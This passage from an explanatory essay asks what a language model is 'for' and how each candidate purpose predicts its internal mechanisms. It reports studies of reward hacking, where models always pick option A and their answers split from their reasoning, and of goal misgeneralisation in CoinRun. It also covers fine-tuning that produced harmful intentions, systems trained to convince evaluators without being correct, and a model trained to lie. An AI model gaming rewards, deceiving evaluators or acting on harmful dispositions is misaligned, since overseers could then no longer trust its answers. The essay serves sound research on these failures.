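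The purposes would start to matter if engineers redesigned the device. Dennett points out that if a certain kind of fake coin became common, the owners would want a more sensitive detector. American engineers would have a reason to exclude quarter-balboas, and Panamanian engineers to exclude quarters. After a few redesigns, the two machines could differ internally in ways that only their purposes would explain.

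### Play-Doh and WD-40

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) argues that a thing gains a new function only when it is redeveloped for a new use. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. When children began to play with it, the manufacturer added colours, made moulds for it and sold it as a toy, which gave it a new function. WD-40 is a spray designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it to loosen rust or as a lubricant, but the makers have left the basic product much as it was, so on this view its function is still to displace water, however well it lubricates.

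This test is stricter than Dennett's, under which the coin device can gain a function without being altered. It is also more useful for predicting mechanisms, because only redevelopment changes the parts.

A language model fresh from pretraining is a text predictor by this test. Developers could already make it act as a rudimentary assistant by placing example conversations before a user's question, and one early prompt contained fourteen. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it is like spraying WD-40 on a hinge. Fine-tuning and training on people's ratings adjust the weights to make the model better at answering questions, which is more like what happened to Play-Doh. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber conclude that a model trained this way is more than a next-token predictor.

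They are probably right about the function, but the new function may not explain most of the mechanism. Adding colours to Play-Doh did not make it soft. Its earlier use as a wallpaper cleaner better explains its softness. In the same way, later training may explain only the parts of a model that it changed.

Their other argument compares a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. They argue that because both models predict tokens, next-token prediction alone can't explain why only the baseball model can tell you who pitched well in the 1970s. A defender of next-token prediction could reply that one model learned to predict text about baseball and the other text about baking. The comparison is good evidence that a purpose has to include the data as well as the objective, as it did for the bank's credit-scoring network, but it doesn't show that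 the models have an objective other than next-token prediction.

People also use the phrase "just a next-token predictor" to argue that language models have no beliefs or understanding. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this kind of argument etiological, because it relies on how the model came about, and judge that it isn't decisive. Knowing what training rewarded doesn't by itself rule out any way the model might earn that reward.

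### Four accounts of what a language model is for

The case for text prediction is that pretraining rewards nothing else, and that the effects of pretraining persist in finished models. McCoy and colleagues' finding that models do better when the right answer is probable text fits this account. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a habit that also fits. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting of a conversation, it wrote no poem and continued the text as though the request were part of a file of computer code.

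The case for calling assistance the purpose is that developers want it and train for it. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the company trains Claude to chat with users and respond warmly to them.

But a person's rating measures whether an answer seems good, so some people think models' real purpose is to earn reward or approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

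The fourth account is that a language model produces characters. A writer using the name janus argued in 2022 that language models are best understood as simulators, and Marks and colleagues credit janus as one of several sources for their own version. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes. Pretraining therefore teaches it to represent many kinds of people. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

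Each account leads to a prediction about internal structure, and some observations would count against it.

| Purpose | Structure it predicts | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Parts that estimate how a document will continue, and work the same way inside and outside conversations | Predictions outside conversations that follow the model's trained preferences and not the statistics of text |
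| Assisting users | Parts that work out what the user needs and whether an answer provides it | Answers that win the user's approval but leave the user worse off |
| Earning reward or approval | Parts that estimate what a grader will accept, and influence the answer | Answers that stay the same when the clues about the grader change |
| Producing characters | Representations of character traits, formed in pretraining and shared between people in stories and the Assistant | Goals or habits that no character in the training text would plausibly have |

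These purposes can all be partly right, so a failed prediction is evidence only that a purpose is not the complete explanation. The prediction about graders applies only to a strong version of the reward account, in which the network represents reward or graders. Training may keep a part because it raises the reward even if the network has no such representation.

### Testing the character account

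The best evidence for characters comes from surprising effects of fine-tuning. When researchers trained models to write insecure code for users who had asked for ordinary code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues argue that a malicious person might slip security flaws into someone's program, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The wider bad behaviour did not appear when the researchers changed the prompts so that users explicitly asked for insecure code, which fits this explanation because writing insecure code on request suggests obedience rather than malice.

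A simpler explanation of the second result is that the models learned to behave badly only when someone asked them to. Evidence from inside a model helps in choosing between this explanation and the character account. In GPT-4o, researchers found a feature that became more active after this kind of fine-tuning and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Strengthening or weakening the feature changed the amount of bad behaviour. The character account predicts these findings, and someone who thought only of reward would have had little reason to look for such a feature.

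Other evidence, however, shows a model doing something that a pure text predictor shouldn't do. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. If the coin landed heads, the model would do a harmless calculation about dice, and if it landed tails, the model would plan the poisoning of a city's water. As the next word of the user's message, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The pretrained model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each outcome about half the probability in tests like this. The finished model's preferences therefore affected its prediction about a coin, even though the user was supposed to be writing the words.

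The observation also poses a problem for the view that only the Assistant has preferences. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. They also consider that the network itself may have acquired preferences, or that it may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would want. They don't think the observation is enough to tell which explanation is right.

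Supporters of this theory attribute many of a model's oddities to poor acting. When a model claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, they suggest that it was trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant and lacked the ability. Each explanation is plausible, but a theory that can explain any unhuman behaviour this way is difficult to refute. It would be easier to test if its supporters listed in advance which mistakes a limited actor could make.

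People also disagree about whether anything besides a character pursues goals. The extreme views are that the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own, and that it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism chooses between characters.

Suppose developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character, Alice, who knows the results but lies. Or it might normally play Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. The answers would be the same, but in the second case no character would be lying. An interchange intervention might distinguish the two. If the model switches characters, replacing its representation of Bob with one of Alice should make it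 report the results again. If Alice is lying, there is no representation of Bob to replace, and changing whatever represents honesty should have more effect.

### When the system pursues something else

Even if everybody agreed on a model's training objective, the model might have learned to pursue something else. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed this possibility for a trained network that itself searches for actions that score well by some internal standard. The problem is inner misalignment if that standard differs from the training objective, and outer misalignment if the training objective differs from what the designers wanted.

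The best-known experiment on this subject uses CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cross levels full of enemies and obstacles. It received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

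This is goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. To separate it from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path, *τ*, that the agent takes. One explanation averages over goals that the agent might be pursuing, and the other averages over fixed rules of behaviour with no goal behind them. The agent has misgeneralised if its reward is low and, on average,

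*p*(*τ* | some goal) > *p*(*τ* | no goal)

The result depends on which goals and rules one considers likely beforehand. As in the example of Maria and the cake, behaviour alone doesn't determine the goal. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just moving right, and the researchers needed further experiments to show that moving right was the more likely explanation. The experiment also doesn't show that the agent searches through possible plans, so it is not a clear case of inner misalignment in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

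Counting coins is a poor way to detect the problem because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Someone who derived the agent's internals from its reward would have predicted a coin detector. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) found signs that the internal state of agents trained in this game doesn't represent the coin at all. The prediction fails because the training levels never required a coin detector, although the reward depended on the coin. A better prediction starts from what an agent must do to succeed on the levels it encounters.

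Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere.

The same ambiguity arises with text. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent might learn to recognise correct code, or to predict what a human engineer would say about it. Both strategies give the right answer on every training example, and their answers differ only when the engineer is wrong.

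### A language model that always chooses A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) adapted the coin experiment to language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on them. One set had 1,266 questions whose right answer was always option A, and another had the same questions with the options shuffled. They then tested every model on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

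The smaller models often learned to choose A. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 33% of the time after training on shuffled options and 99% of the time after training on the set where A was always right. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 26%, about what it would score by always choosing A. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but Llama 3.1-8B, which is also larger than Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 94% of the time.

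Some of the models that chose A could still do the mathematics. Each model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and sometimes it reached the right number, and even rejected A, before choosing A. Another language model judged that this mismatch occurred on 66% of the questions Qwen2.5-3B answered, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. A stricter check, which only looked for the right number at the end of the reasoning, found the mismatch on 19% of questions, compared with none after training on shuffled options. The true rate is uncertain because the two measures differ so much, but both were much lower after training on shuffled options.

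The training rewarded only the chosen letter and the format, so it did not directly reward worse reasoning. The researchers also kept each model's original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights. The models could therefore still do mathematics, but the added weights often stopped that ability from determining the answer. The separation between reasoning and answer may come partly from the order of training, because in the early stages the models had to answer without reasoning or before reasoning.

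The habit also spread to 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, on which Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the training run, compared with 24% to 32% after training on shuffled options. On a question that offered a harmful choice and an honest one, it chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. Swapping the options shows that the model had acquired a preference for the letter A, though someone who saw only the first version might have concluded that it had acquired bad values.

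### Does later training build new parts?

If later training mostly redirects mechanisms from pretraining, we should base most of our predictions about a model's mechanisms on its pretraining objective, text prediction. If later training builds many new mechanisms, we need to start from the later objectives.

Comparisons of models before and after this training mostly favour redirection. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually work well on the finished model too, which suggests that most features keep their meaning. One study found that under 1% of features were specific to the finished model, and these tended to concern refusals, false information and other matters that arise mainly in conversations with an assistant. Another found a direction in the activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already existed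 in the pretrained models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this evidence. Features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features created by later training, so researchers may be finding reused features because those are the ones their tools can detect. A few new features could also have large effects. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, a small set of added weights was enough to override correct reasoning.

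Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new capabilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with rewards that a computer can check. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

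1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

For example, suppose the original model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the chance to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 10% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

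Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new kinds of reasoning. They read the original model's reasoning on the hardest school problems it solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new patterns of reasoning.

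Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, reply that improving old skills can create a new capability. If a model gets each of a problem's five independent steps right 30% of the time, it has about a 0.24% chance (0.3⁵) of solving the whole problem. At 70% per step, that chance is about 17% (0.7⁵). They tested this with invented systems of algebra, training models only on single operations and testing them on problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates for the steps.

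The two sides disagree partly about when a rare success counts as a capability. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if it fails in 128 attempts. A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024 attempts, which Yue and colleagues consider a realistic number. The same model could therefore have the capability by one standard but not the other. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success, so the model would lack the capability unless a better prompt made it reliable.

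Neither result requires a new mechanism. A model can become more reliable at every step because training has strengthened parts it already had, but training could also have built better parts for each step. We can't distinguish these explanations by counting successes. The steering experiment by Balasubramanian and colleagues is more direct evidence of redirection, because it made a pretrained model better at mathematics without changing the weights.

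Whether later training creates new mechanisms may depend on how much of it there is. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar codes and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They expect that extending later training much further would leave more room for new mechanisms. Developers did expand it considerably during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not notice their character account becoming less useful.

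### Stating the purpose before looking

Someone who predicts a language model's parts from its purpose should therefore state that purpose, name the training stage it came from, and work out which parts they would predict from the rival purposes.

Suppose a researcher finds an internal state that activates just before a model refuses a harmful request. If the state came from pretraining, it should exist in the pretrained model and activate before refusals of any kind in ordinary documents. If it represents a character trait, it should also activate when a conscientious person in a story refuses to do something wrong. If it exists to help users, it should respond to the harm the request would do. If it exists to win approval, it should respond to signs of what a grader would object to, even when the harm stays the same.

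The researcher can test all four predictions, and more than one may be correct. The state might begin as a representation of reluctant people and later take on the function of stopping harmful answers, just as Play-Doh later became a toy. In that case, pretraining would explain what the state represents, and later training would explain why it now leads to a refusal.

Explaining a system can also require assigning different purposes to its components. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward, and the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. In the models that always chose A, the reasoning still served to solve the problem, while the choice of letter served to earn the reward. Assuming a single purpose for such a model would have led to a wrong prediction about either its reasoning or its choice of letter.
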